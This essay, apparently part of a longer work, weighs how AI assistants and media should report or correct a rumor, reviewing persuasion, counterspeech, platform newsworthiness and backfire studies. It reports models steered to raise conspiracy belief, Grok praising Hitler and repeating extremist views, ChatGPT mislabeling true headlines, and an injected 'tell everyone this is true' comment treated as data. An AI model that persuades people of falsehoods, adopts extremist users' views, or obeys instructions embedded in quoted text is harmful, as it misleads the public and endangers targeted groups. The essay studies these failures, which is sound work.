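People can believe the same rumor for different reasons. One resident of Dunmere may have seen a photograph of an empty vegetable bed, while another trusts a cousin who passed the story on. An assistant can address each person's reasons privately, as soon as they ask and at whatever length they will tolerate. A newspaper prints one correction for all its readers and cannot respond to each reader's objections. A patient friend could do what the assistant does for one or two people, but hardly for thousands at once.

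The best-known test of this idea is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In it, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against their theory. Others talked to the model about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

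In the first experiment, about 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with about 2% of the control group. If crossing the midpoint counts as giving up a belief, then c, the benefit per already exposed person, was about 0.25, compared with the invented value of 0.10 in the Dunmere example. The comparison is rough, because someone who drops from 60 to 45 has become doubtful but may still half believe the theory.

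Later experiments suggest that the model persuades people mainly through the evidence it presents. *Just the Facts* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that the effect largely disappeared when the model was told to persuade people without facts or evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues, also in 2025, told some of 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and this made no significant difference. These results are encouraging if the aim is understanding as well as agreement. In an example from Cepollaro and colleagues, someone falsely claims that dieting has no health benefits. A reply that attacks the speaker's credibility persuades nine people out of ten, but they do not really learn why the claim is false. A reply that presents data persuades five out of ten, and they learn why the claim is false.

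Conversation may also persuade people more than a written message from the same model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations with two OpenAI models shifted opinions 41% and 52% more than a short written message did. Only about 40% of the effect remained after a month, so the lasting change that Costello and colleagues found may not extend to ordinary political opinions. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

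A persuasive assistant can also spread the beliefs it is supposed to correct. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants also rated the model more favorably when it argued for the theory. But a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Talking to a persuasive model therefore leads people toward the truth only if the company or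 person instructing the model wants it to.

These experiments make a strong case that an assistant should answer a willing user fully. People who already believe a conspiracy theory can change their minds when someone addresses their reasons, and the change can last for months. But the participants had agreed to join a study and stayed for the conversation, so the experiments do not show what happens to people who never ask, or who tag a chatbot only to mock an opponent. If the most committed believers in Dunmere never raise the subject with an assistant, even a very persuasive one cannot change their minds directly.

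### Helping people write their own replies

People who never consult an assistant may still see replies from neighbors under the group's post. *The role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues) notes that many bystanders stay out of such arguments because they lack time, fear a backlash or don't know what to say. AI could help them decide whether to reply and help them draft the reply. This would partly answer McGowan's complaint about fairness, because people other than the targets could do more of the work. But the paper also warns that automated replies could flood online discussions, and that readers may find them manipulative or inauthentic.

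Drafting a good reply requires choosing a strategy as well as finding the facts. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes eight strategies, with sample replies to the claim that immigrants are "invading and stealing our resources". One reply cites migrants' contribution to public finances, another points out how much the British Empire took from its colonies, and a third expresses sympathy for the speaker's unemployment but says that immigrants did not cause it.

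Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025), in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, asked three models to answer 152 conspiracy posts from X in late 2024. About 10% of the replies contained invented facts, sources or figures. The two smaller models often repeated hashtags such as #QAnon, so their replies helped to promote the ideas they were meant to counter. GPT-4o did this less often, but it treated fear as the main motive in 52% of cases, while human readers saw that motive in fewer than 5% of the posts. The rate of invented facts may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026, but better factual knowledge alone would not stop a model from misjudging why someone posted a claim.

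A more recent experiment, reported in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), left people in control of the writing. The 550 participants were randomly assigned to reply to vaccine-skeptical posts alone or with one of three AI tools. People writing alone rated their replies' effectiveness at 5.69 out of 7 on average, while the averages with AI ranged from 5.98 to 6.16. However, people who used AI thought their replies sounded less like themselves, and they were no more willing to post them. Because the writers judged their own work, the ratings do not show whether a skeptical reader would have found the AI-assisted replies more convincing.

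Li and colleagues worry that replacing human voices with AI would deprive counterspeech of its moral and civic force. Langton's account of blocking helps explain why. A neighbor who writes "You don't speak for us" can challenge the group's claim to represent Dunmere, even if an assistant helped with the wording. If the same sentence came from an automated account, readers would wonder whether anyone in Dunmere had objected.

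## The case for reporting what was said

Suppose the mayor of Dunmere repeats the vegetable story at a council meeting. A local editor who favors strategic silence would hesitate to print the remark, and one who favors rebuttal would open with the fact that nobody has stolen anything. A third view is that the remark is news because residents will soon vote on whether to keep the mayor and are entitled to know what the mayor told the council. A newspaper or an assistant should report the words accurately and name the speaker, without arguing with the claim.

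A US appeals court came close to writing this view into law in 1977. The New York Times had reported that officials of the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, had accused certain scientists who defended the pesticide DDT of lying for money. The scientists sued. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*, the court sided with the newspaper and explained that "what is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made". Its rule, known as neutral reportage, protected only reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organization made against public figures. Reporters who endorsed or distorted the charge lost the protection. The Supreme Court has never adopted the rule, and some state courts have rejected it.

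The case for reporting what was said depends on the difference between reporting a claim and making it. A reporter who writes only "The mayor said that immigrants steal vegetables" has told readers nothing untrue if the mayor said it, even though the mayor's claim is false.

### Why people might be entitled to the words

The accountability argument applies mainly to people with power. If the Dunmere newspaper writes that the mayor "raised concerns about the gardens", it spares readers an insult but also protects the mayor from voters who would have objected to the mayor's actual words. Phillips came to worry about this when news outlets stopped faithfully reporting Trump's most outrageous statements.

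A second argument appeals to the autonomy of the person asking. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government may not restrict speech merely because listeners might come to believe something false. He reasoned that people who think for themselves could not let the state decide which arguments they hear. Scanlon later found this principle too rigid, and it limits only governments and does not oblige anyone to pass a message on. But it suggests that an assistant needs a good reason to withhold the contents of a speech from an adult who asks for them.

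The third argument is distrust of gatekeepers, which AI companies have applied to themselves. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that decided which speeches its users could read about would have a similar power.

These arguments support different conclusions. Accountability gives a newspaper a strong reason to quote the mayor, but little reason to quote a fringe group of a few dozen people. Autonomy is a reason to quote the group's post as well, but only to someone who asks about it, so it cannot justify putting the post on the front page.

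The people under attack often want the exact words too. The journalist Ida B. Wells took figures and accounts from white sources for *A Red Record* (1895), her study of lynching in the United States, so that white readers could not dismiss them as inventions. "Out of their own mouths shall the murderers be condemned," she wrote. An immigrant family in Dunmere might need the full text of the group's post to judge whether it contains a threat, and to show it to the police. Researchers need the exact wording because a summary can leave out the coded phrases they are trying to trace.

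### When an accurate report helps the speaker

The main objection is that repeating a provocation without comment helps the provocateur. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy announced in Wheeling, West Virginia, that he had a list of 205 Communists in the State Department. He changed the number to 57 the next day and to 81 later that month. Many newspapers accurately reported each charge and attributed it to him, and their reports helped make him one of the most powerful politicians in the country.

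Defenders of reporting can reply that a reporter can attribute a claim accurately without staying neutral about whether it is true. A reporter could have written that McCarthy had given three different numbers in two weeks, which would have been at least as accurate as "McCarthy says 81". In Dunmere, the newspaper could report that the mayor accused immigrants of stealing and that the gardeners have had no thefts. This differs from a rebuttal mainly in its purpose, which is to help readers understand what the mayor did. Even before anyone has established whether the claim is false, the reporter can say that the mayor offered no evidence.

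Judges have disagreed about how much context a journalist must give the audience. In 1985 the Danish television reporter Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed members of the Greenjackets, a group of racist youths, and broadcast a few minutes of their insults against Black people and immigrants. Danish courts convicted Jersild of helping to spread the insults. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 12 votes to 7, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The majority thought that the program as a whole did not aim to promote racism, and that courts should not choose journalists' reporting techniques for them. Some dissenters objected that Jersild had cut hours of interviews down to the crudest remarks and should at least have added a clear statement of disapproval.

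Adding context answers only part of the objection. In the formula for the Dunmere rumor, context should lower h, the share of new listeners who come to believe the claim. It does much less to lower A, the reward to the speaker, because a mayor who wanted a headline gets one with or without the context.

### Meta's newsworthiness allowance

In 2016, Facebook used its rules on nudity to remove a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which newspapers had printed for decades. After global criticism, the company created a formal exception that October, the "newsworthiness allowance", according to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*. Fortune (2016) cited a report that some employees had also wanted to delete Trump campaign posts as hate speech at the time, that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had overruled them, and that some content reviewers had threatened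 to quit.

Under the current rules, a post needs an allowance only if it may violate Meta's standards. Ordinary reviewers cannot grant one, but they can escalate the post to Meta's Content Policy team. The team considers whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or expresses a view being debated in a political process. It also considers whether the speech is political, whether the country is at war or holding an election, and whether its press is free. It then weighs the public interest against the risk of physical, emotional or financial harm. If the post stays up, Meta can put a warning screen over it and restrict it to adults. An allowance may be "narrow", for a single post, or "scaled", for something like a phrase that appears in many posts.

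Meta has published these yearly counts:

| Year ending June 1 | Allowances | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 (19%) | not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 (13%) | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 (44%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 6 |

These numbers are tiny for a company with billions of users. Most of the offensive speech Meta leaves up never needs an allowance, so the numbers don't measure how much of it there is. Meta's ordinary rules exempt people who quote hate to condemn it, and some posts that once needed an allowance no longer do because the company loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. Politicians' share of allowances grew because theirs rose from 9 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while everyone else's fell from 60 to 24.

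From 2019 Facebook presumed that politicians' posts were newsworthy. Zuckerberg said in 2020 that "seeing speech from politicians is in the public interest", but Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020) reports that he ruled out exceptions for posts that might lead to violence or stop people from voting. The company dropped the presumption in 2021, after the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, examined Facebook's suspension of Trump. Meta now treats the speaker's identity as one factor among several.

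The Board has found mistakes in both directions. In 2021 it restored a video, shared by a regional news outlet, of Colombian protesters whose chant against their president included a homophobic slur. Facebook had removed the video, and nobody had escalated it to the staff who could have granted an allowance. The protesters used the slur against a head of state during mass protests, and viewers could hardly have learned what they were chanting from a version that left the slur out.

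Two years later the Board overruled Meta for being too lenient. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had told political opponents in a live video that they could choose between the courts and a beating. Meta's policy staff agreed that the video broke the rules on violence but left it up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove it because the threat was severe and Hun Sen had a record of intimidating opponents. Cambodians had an obvious interest in knowing that their leader was threatening people, but a news report could have told them without delivering the threat directly to the people he wanted to frighten, as the video on his own page did.

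### X's public-interest exception

X, formerly Twitter, has a narrower rule. In 2019 the company acknowledged that it had left up some rule-breaking tweets in the public interest without making clear when or how it decided to, and it introduced a notice to cover such tweets. When it clarified its treatment of "world leaders" later that year, Axios found it hard to see where the platform drew a line (*Twitter's "rules" essentially give elected officials a free pass*, 2019).

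The exception X currently describes applies only to high-profile accounts of officeholders, candidates, nominees and registered parties. The enforcement team passes an eligible post to the Trust & Safety team, which considers the local context and the potential for offline harm and recommends what to do. Senior Trust & Safety leaders then decide whether to remove the post or cover it with a notice. They are more likely to keep it if it addresses other officials in a public debate or has value as a public record, and more likely to remove it if it includes a call to action that could harm a specific person or group.

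X also ranks its rules by how readily it will make exceptions to them. It is relatively willing to make exceptions for hateful conduct, abuse and graphic media. It is unlikely to make them for threats of violence, encouragement of suicide or lies about how to vote, and does not expect to make any for terrorist groups. The best-known use of the notice is a hard case by this standard. In May 2020 Twitter applied it to Trump's tweet about protests in Minneapolis, which said "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", because the company judged that the tweet glorified violence.

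The notice is the most useful part of the policy for an AI company to study. Readers can click through to the post, but X restricts likes, reposts and sharing, and its algorithm does not recommend it. People who want to know what an official said can find out, while the post reaches fewer people who were not looking for it. In Dunmere, the mayor's post could qualify if the account were prominent enough, but the fringe group's could not. Both posts would be eligible for Meta's allowance. X gives no yearly count with its policy, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it uses the exception.

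### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI has written the most specific rules about material that a user supplies. Its October 2025 Model Spec lets a model translate or summarize such text. It also distinguishes quoted text from the user's own words and gives quoted text no authority as instructions. If a comment in the Dunmere thread reads "tell everyone this is true", an assistant summarizing the thread should report the comment and not obey it. The permission to translate does not settle whether the model should add a correction that nobody requested.

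OpenAI revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 rewrite left the chain of command and the absolute prohibitions essentially unchanged, so the rule on supplied text probably survived in some form. The October version tells models to approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A resident who is clearly angry about immigration should therefore get the same account of the mayor's speech as anyone else. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

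Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, though some specialized models don't fully fit it. Its short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to build biological weapons but not quoting a hateful post. For most requests, Claude has to weigh harms and benefits. One factor is how much its help adds to what is already freely available, which favors translating a post that the user has pasted in. The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can explain what a doctrine means to believers without endorsing it.

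The constitution is more explicit than the OpenAI rules described above about the difference between answering and volunteering. Claude should hold what it does without instructions to a higher standard than what it has been asked to do. It should generally keep its opinions on contested political issues to itself, but offer relevant information by default and avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Claude would therefore translate the mayor's speech on request and mention that there have been no thefts, without adding a view on immigration policy.

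xAI began to publish Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode. The instructions from that July told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. In Dunmere, a search for all sides could give the people who invented the vegetable story an equal place in the answer. Another line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it the same month. None of these lines distinguishes between describing an offensive post and agreeing with it.

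In July 2025 Grok's public account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a faulty update, live for about 16 hours, that included an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. The company said this led Grok to pick up extremist views from users' posts. Grok repeated such views in its own voice, whereas a faithful report of the posts would have told readers what the users believed.

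### Newsworthiness for an audience of one

Editors judge newsworthiness by asking whether the public needs to know something, a test that has little use when a resident privately asks an assistant what the mayor said, because the resident has already decided that the answer is worth having. The speaker's importance also matters less. A fringe group's post would never deserve a front page, but someone who has found it in a neighbor's feed has a good reason to ask what it means.

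The test would instead have to start from what the user has asked for and already has. If the resident pastes in the post and asks for a translation, the assistant should translate it fully and accurately, including the insults, since a softened version would mislead a resident who needs to know how hostile the post is. If the resident asks in general terms what people are saying about the gardens, it would usually be enough to paraphrase the rumor, give its source and say that there were no thefts. The assistant could give the exact wording if the resident asked for it. If nobody has asked about the rumor, the older editorial test applies again.

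Some texts would need further limits even when a user asks for them. A post that gives an immigrant family's home address can harm that family however carefully the assistant attributes it, so the assistant should describe the threat and omit the address. A recruiting message can still attract recruits when quoted. X and Meta both consider such harms in their balancing tests, but they have staff who can examine a single post for as long as necessary.

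An AI company cannot send each request to a policy team, so nearly every rule it writes is what Meta calls a scaled allowance, which applies to everyone who sends a similar message. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy. Most people who ask for a translation of the mayor's speech probably want to understand it. A request to translate the speech into six languages and shorten each version for social media is more likely to come from someone who wants to spread it.

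The assistant also cannot be sure that its audience is one person. Other companies build products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI notes that a model used this way cannot determine whether there is a separate end user or what that user will see. A summary written for a program may end up on a public website. The assistant should therefore name the speaker in the same sentence as the claim, so that anyone who copies the sentence also copies the attribution. When its replies are clearly public, as Grok's are on X, the assistant can answer a question about the mayor's post without repeating the insult, because readers of the thread can already see the original.

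## Whether a correction spreads belief in the claim it repeats

Researchers have directly tested whether people who first learn of a rumor from a newspaper's correction end up believing it more than if the paper had stayed silent, and have found little evidence that they do. Psychologists used to worry about this effect, and many advised communicators to avoid repeating myths at all. Corrections can have other drawbacks.

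### Why a denial might backfire

The worry began with the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeated. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first found the effect with obscure trivia, and later with marketing claims and news headlines. A familiar statement is easier to take in, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They may also assume that many others believe something they keep hearing. In one experiment the paper describes, repetition made false headlines more believable even when the repeated versions were labeled false.

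Such a label may fail because people forget it sooner than they forget the claim. People recognize a claim quickly and automatically, and it stays familiar for a long time. Remembering who said it and whether it was true takes more effort and gets harder with time. A subscriber who reads the Dunmere correction on Monday might notice an empty lettuce bed a week later and think of immigrants and theft, but forget that the newspaper had denied the connection.

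Even after a clear and credible correction, people continue to rely on the claim to some extent in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used a story about a footballer who misses a match, supposedly because of a failed drug test. Readers who later learn that a drug test was not the reason may still bring up drugs when asked how the club could avoid such problems. This may be because the correction gives no other reason for the player's absence, and people prefer a wrong explanation to none.

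Familiarity backfire is a much stronger claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues count a correction as backfiring only if people end up believing the myth more than they did before, or more than people who received no correction. A correction that wears off within a week does not meet that definition.

Much of the early advice against repeating myths relied on an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues describe in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024). Participants read a flyer that presented myths and facts about the flu vaccine side by side, and immediately afterward they could tell them apart almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, they misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they had a lower opinion of the vaccine than people who had never seen the flyer. Guides such as the first edition of *The Debunking Handbook* (2011)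 advised communicators to repeat myths as little as possible.

### Testing claims that almost nobody knew

By 2020 several attempts to reproduce the effect had failed, but most had used myths that participants might already have known. Backfire should be most likely when a correction introduces people to a claim, since the first encounter adds the most familiarity. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this case in three online experiments with 1,718 people in the United States. The experiments partly tested advice from the 2011 handbook, which Lewandowsky had co-written.

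The researchers began with 48 claims, asked a separate group of 91 people how familiar each one was, and kept six false and six true claims that hardly anyone knew. One of the true ones was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. In the first experiment, one group saw nothing, a second saw only the claims, a third saw only fact-checks, and a fourth saw the claims and then the fact-checks. Each fact-check repeated the claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The fact-checks gave no reasons because people remember a correction better when it comes with an explanation, and the researchers wanted to make it as likely as possible that familiarity would increase belief in the false claims.

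A week later, participants rated how much they agreed with statements that would follow from each claim, such as that Facebook was spending money to promote inoffensive language. They rated the claims themselves afterwards, because asking about a claim directly requires stating it, and doing that first would have introduced the claim to the people who had seen nothing.

The table shows the average scores for the false claims in all three experiments, on scales from 0 to 10. "Reasoning" refers to the indirect statements and "belief" to the direct ratings. If the fact-checks backfired, people who saw only fact-checks would have higher scores than people who saw nothing.

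| What people saw a week earlier | Exp. 1 reasoning | Exp. 1 belief | Exp. 2 reasoning | Exp. 2 belief | Exp. 3 reasoning | Exp. 3 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.06 | 4.38 | 5.01 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 4.52 |
| Claim only | 5.31 | 4.81 | 5.51 | 5.06 | not tested | not tested |
| Fact-check only | 5.40 | 4.39 | 4.99 | 3.99 | 4.74 | 4.02 |
| Claim, then fact-check | 5.04 | 3.86 | 4.98 | 3.82 | not tested | not tested |

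The first experiment found a small backfire effect in the reasoning scores, 5.40 against 5.06, but none in the belief ratings. The second repeated the comparison with larger groups, and the difference disappeared. In the third, the fact-checks lowered both scores. Some participants in that experiment had to hold a complicated pattern of seven dots in mind while reading each fact-check, which should have made the correction harder to remember. They scored 5.08 for reasoning and 4.16 for belief, which left them no worse off than people who had seen nothing.

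The pooled reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if the fact-checks had no effect than if they had one. The pooled belief ratings were inconclusive but leaned toward the fact-checks having helped. The researchers concluded that corrections do not easily spread misinformation to new audiences, and that advice never to repeat a myth had been unwarranted. The 2020 edition of the handbook likewise advises communicators not to withhold corrections for fear that they will backfire.

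Familiarity still seems to weaken corrections over time. In the second experiment, people tested within minutes of reading only the fact-checks rated the false claims at 2.37, compared with 3.99 for those tested a week later. The fact-checks' effect on belief in the true claims did not fade. People who had seen nothing rated those claims at 3.77, while those who had read only the fact-checks rated them at 5.56 within minutes and 5.71 after a week. Familiarity and any memory of the label both encourage belief in a true claim, but they work against each other when the claim is false, and after a week they seem to roughly cancel out.

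### When the denial itself is suspicious

Denying something that nobody has suggested may be an exception. Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, studied sentences such as "the car was not blue" in stories that had never mentioned a blue car. To understand such a sentence, readers may have to think about a blue car, and the extra effort could make the idea more familiar. In the first experiment, a denial on its own led students to rely more on the detail it denied. But that experiment used only one passage, and the effect was not statistically significant in a second experiment that used six.

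Prike and colleagues suspect that the odd wording caused this result. If a story suddenly says that a big table "turned out to be not square", readers may wonder why the writer mentioned its shape and conclude that there was some reason to think it was square. Prike and colleagues therefore wrote news reports that denied a possible cause of an event, like the footballer's absence, and checked beforehand that the denials did not sound strange. In their first two experiments, with 276 and 604 people, a denial on its own did not make readers rely more on the denied cause, either immediately or a week later.

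Their third experiment, with another 276 people, included two denials that readers had reason to distrust. A city spokesperson said that a new stadium had not caused the budget deficit, and an athlete's agent said that the athlete had not failed a drug test. The denials made no significant difference on rating scales, but in written answers, participants blamed the denied cause more often after reading the denial. One participant wrote that officials had ruled out the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

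The written answers are weak evidence, because people who read no denial rarely mentioned the cause, so their scores could hardly have been lower. But the participant's reasoning has some merit, since officials do sometimes deny things because they are true. An assistant correcting the Dunmere rumor would do better to cite the gardeners, who would know about any thefts and have no reason to hide them, than a council that some residents accuse of protecting the thieves.

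### Vaccine myths and reminders

Other vaccine studies besides the one on the flu flyer have reported backfire. In 2017, Pluviano and colleagues found that people who read vaccine myths beside the facts believed more strongly a week later that vaccines cause autism. They found a similar pattern among parents in 2019, but the studies had only 120 and 60 participants.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 experiment with 380 people in the United Kingdom. They added a group that saw only the myths, each labeled as a myth, because this format should be especially likely to backfire. Neither the labeled myths nor the myths with facts beneath them left people with stronger misconceptions than a control group that had read general advice on safe healthcare. The myths with facts reduced belief in the autism link and worry about side effects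 immediately afterward, while the labeled myths alone made no clear difference. Neither format changed how willing people were to vaccinate.

The same study shows how ordinary noise can look like backfire. Immediately after reading the myths and facts, 5% of people scored higher on vaccine concerns than they had before, but so did 20% of the control group, who had read nothing about vaccine safety. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, link apparent backfire to questions that people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next.

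Repeating a myth may even make its correction work better for people who have already heard the myth. Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, showed 52 students false headlines and then corrected them in different ways. Belief fell most when the students saw the false headline again, labeled as false, just before the true one. Eye tracking showed that they also looked sooner at the changed detail, presumably because they knew from the reminder what to look for. The same format worked best in the experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues, which included further tests after a week or a month. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers of invented news stories likewise relied less on a retracted explanation when the story reminded them of it.

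Reminders work partly by helping people remember that a claim was corrected. Kemp and colleagues showed younger and older adults false headlines once or three times before correcting them. Extra exposure helped people recall the true version if they remembered the correction, but caused more errors if they had forgotten it. Everyone in these reminder experiments had seen the false claim before the correction, so the results are evidence about c, the benefit to people who already know a claim, not about h.

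### Doubt about true news

A correction can do harm even if nobody comes to believe the claim it repeats. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), who showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts made people more skeptical of true statements, and many also reduced belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to be statistically significant.

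One of the American fact-checks drew attention to the politician who had made the claim. It lowered ratings of false statements by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and ratings of true statements by about 0.11. People who saw it were therefore better at telling true from false, unlike people who saw the media literacy tips or the news about misinformation. But most people encounter far more true news than false, so even a small loss of trust in true news could outweigh the benefit. All the effects, including the loss of trust, had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later.

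Warnings about misinformation do not have to make people doubt true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation. The briefing made people more skeptical of false claims but not of true ones. However, the gap between their ratings of the two grew by only 0.23 points on a seven-point scale.

A fact-check can also change what people think their neighbors believe. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics. After the Games, people who had seen fact-checks of the false posts were no more likely to believe those posts, but were slightly more likely to think that their fellow citizens did. This effect was about an eighth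 of a standard deviation, and confirming true posts had a much larger effect on belief in those posts. Still, the small effect could matter in Dunmere, where an immigrant family that overestimates how many neighbors believe the rumor may feel unwelcome without cause.

### When the fact-checker gets it wrong

An AI system may also "correct" a true claim. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. These correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but they confirmed only three of the true ones, labeled four false, and were inconclusive on the other 13.

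Overall, the ChatGPT fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9 points, though there were only two such headlines. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in the true ones.

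ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 52%, counting every "unsure" as an error. Current assistants can look up recent news, but they can still be wrong, and people may believe them when they are. ChatGPT often hedged by saying that a story was possible but that it had no information about it. If an assistant said this about thefts in Dunmere, it could make the rumor sound more plausible. It could instead say that the gardeners report no thefts.

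Even accurate AI corrections may do little to help people recognize later false rumors. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot falsehoods on their own.

### How to word a correction

The handbook by Lewandowsky and colleagues recommends a version of the truth sandwich, a format that the linguist George Lakoff and other media critics have urged on journalists since 2018. In the handbook's version, a correction states the fact, mentions the myth only once, explains why the myth is wrong, and then restates the fact.

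The explanation is the best-supported part of this advice. In the 2023 vaccine experiment, showing myths with facts beneath them reduced misconceptions, while showing the same myths with only a label made no clear difference. Communicators also need not worry much about giving too many reasons. According to the handbook, the only study to test this directly found that adding relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further. Mentioning the myth only once is a sensible precaution. Ecker and colleagues point out that one mention makes clear what the correction is about, while further mentions add familiarity without any obvious benefit.

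There is less evidence for putting the fact first. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) reviews experiments in which truth sandwiches corrected beliefs, but less effectively than ordinary debunks, which often begin with the false claim. Readers were, however, less suspicious of the motives behind truth sandwiches. The most effective format in the reminder experiments also began with the false headline. Wording may matter less than this advice suggests, since Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You’re Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style of a correction had minimal effect.

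A newspaper still has a practical reason to start with the fact, because many people read only the headline. If the headline is "Are immigrants stealing vegetables?" instead of "No thefts at community gardens", they see the rumor but not the answer.

### What the experiments imply for h

In the formula for the Dunmere rumor, h is the average harm of first hearing a claim inside a correction. The 2020 experiments by Ecker and colleagues come close to measuring it, because they compare people who saw a claim only in a fact-check with people who never saw it. Across the three experiments, the average reasoning score was 5.01 for people who saw only the fact-checks and 5.06 for those who saw nothing, which suggests h is about zero. The belief ratings were 4.10 and 4.40, respectively, so h could be slightly negative.

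However, the experiments could not detect an h as small as the 0.01 in the Dunmere example. If one participant in a hundred had moved six points up the scale, the average would have risen by 0.06, which is less than the margin of error. An effect that small could still matter to a broadcaster with a million viewers.

The data also give a rough worst case if h and c are measured in points on the reasoning scale instead of believers. Within the margin of error, h could be as high as about 0.10. For people who had already seen the claim, the fact-check lowered the score by 0.27 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. With those values of c, the break-even share would be between about 16% and 27% of the audience. With the best estimate of h, there is no break-even share. These fact-checks gave no reasons, so a fuller rebuttal would probably do better.

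All these scores measure belief. The researchers decided who saw each fact-check, so the scores cannot measure how many people would pass the rumor on or look up the group behind it. They also don't measure hatred. A reader may accept that there were no thefts and still think immigrants' honesty is a fair subject for debate, which is the injustice Lepoutre describes. Ecker and colleagues raise a similar concern about an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax". Listeners may believe the official, but the word "tax" can lead people who dislike taxes to see climate change as a threat.

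## Whether public replies and notes carry a post further

The Dunmere newspaper knows roughly how many people will read its correction, but someone who replies to the fringe group's post on a social platform can't predict how far the post will then spread. The platform's ranking system may count the reply as a sign of interest and show the post to more people. The replier's followers may see the post above the reply, and an argument may attract onlookers who add more replies. Any of these would raise N, the number of people who first learn of the claim from the response.

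### What a reply is worth to a ranking system

X's ranking system is unusually well documented, because the company has published much of its code. X describes a post's score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. A model estimates how likely a given user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

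score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

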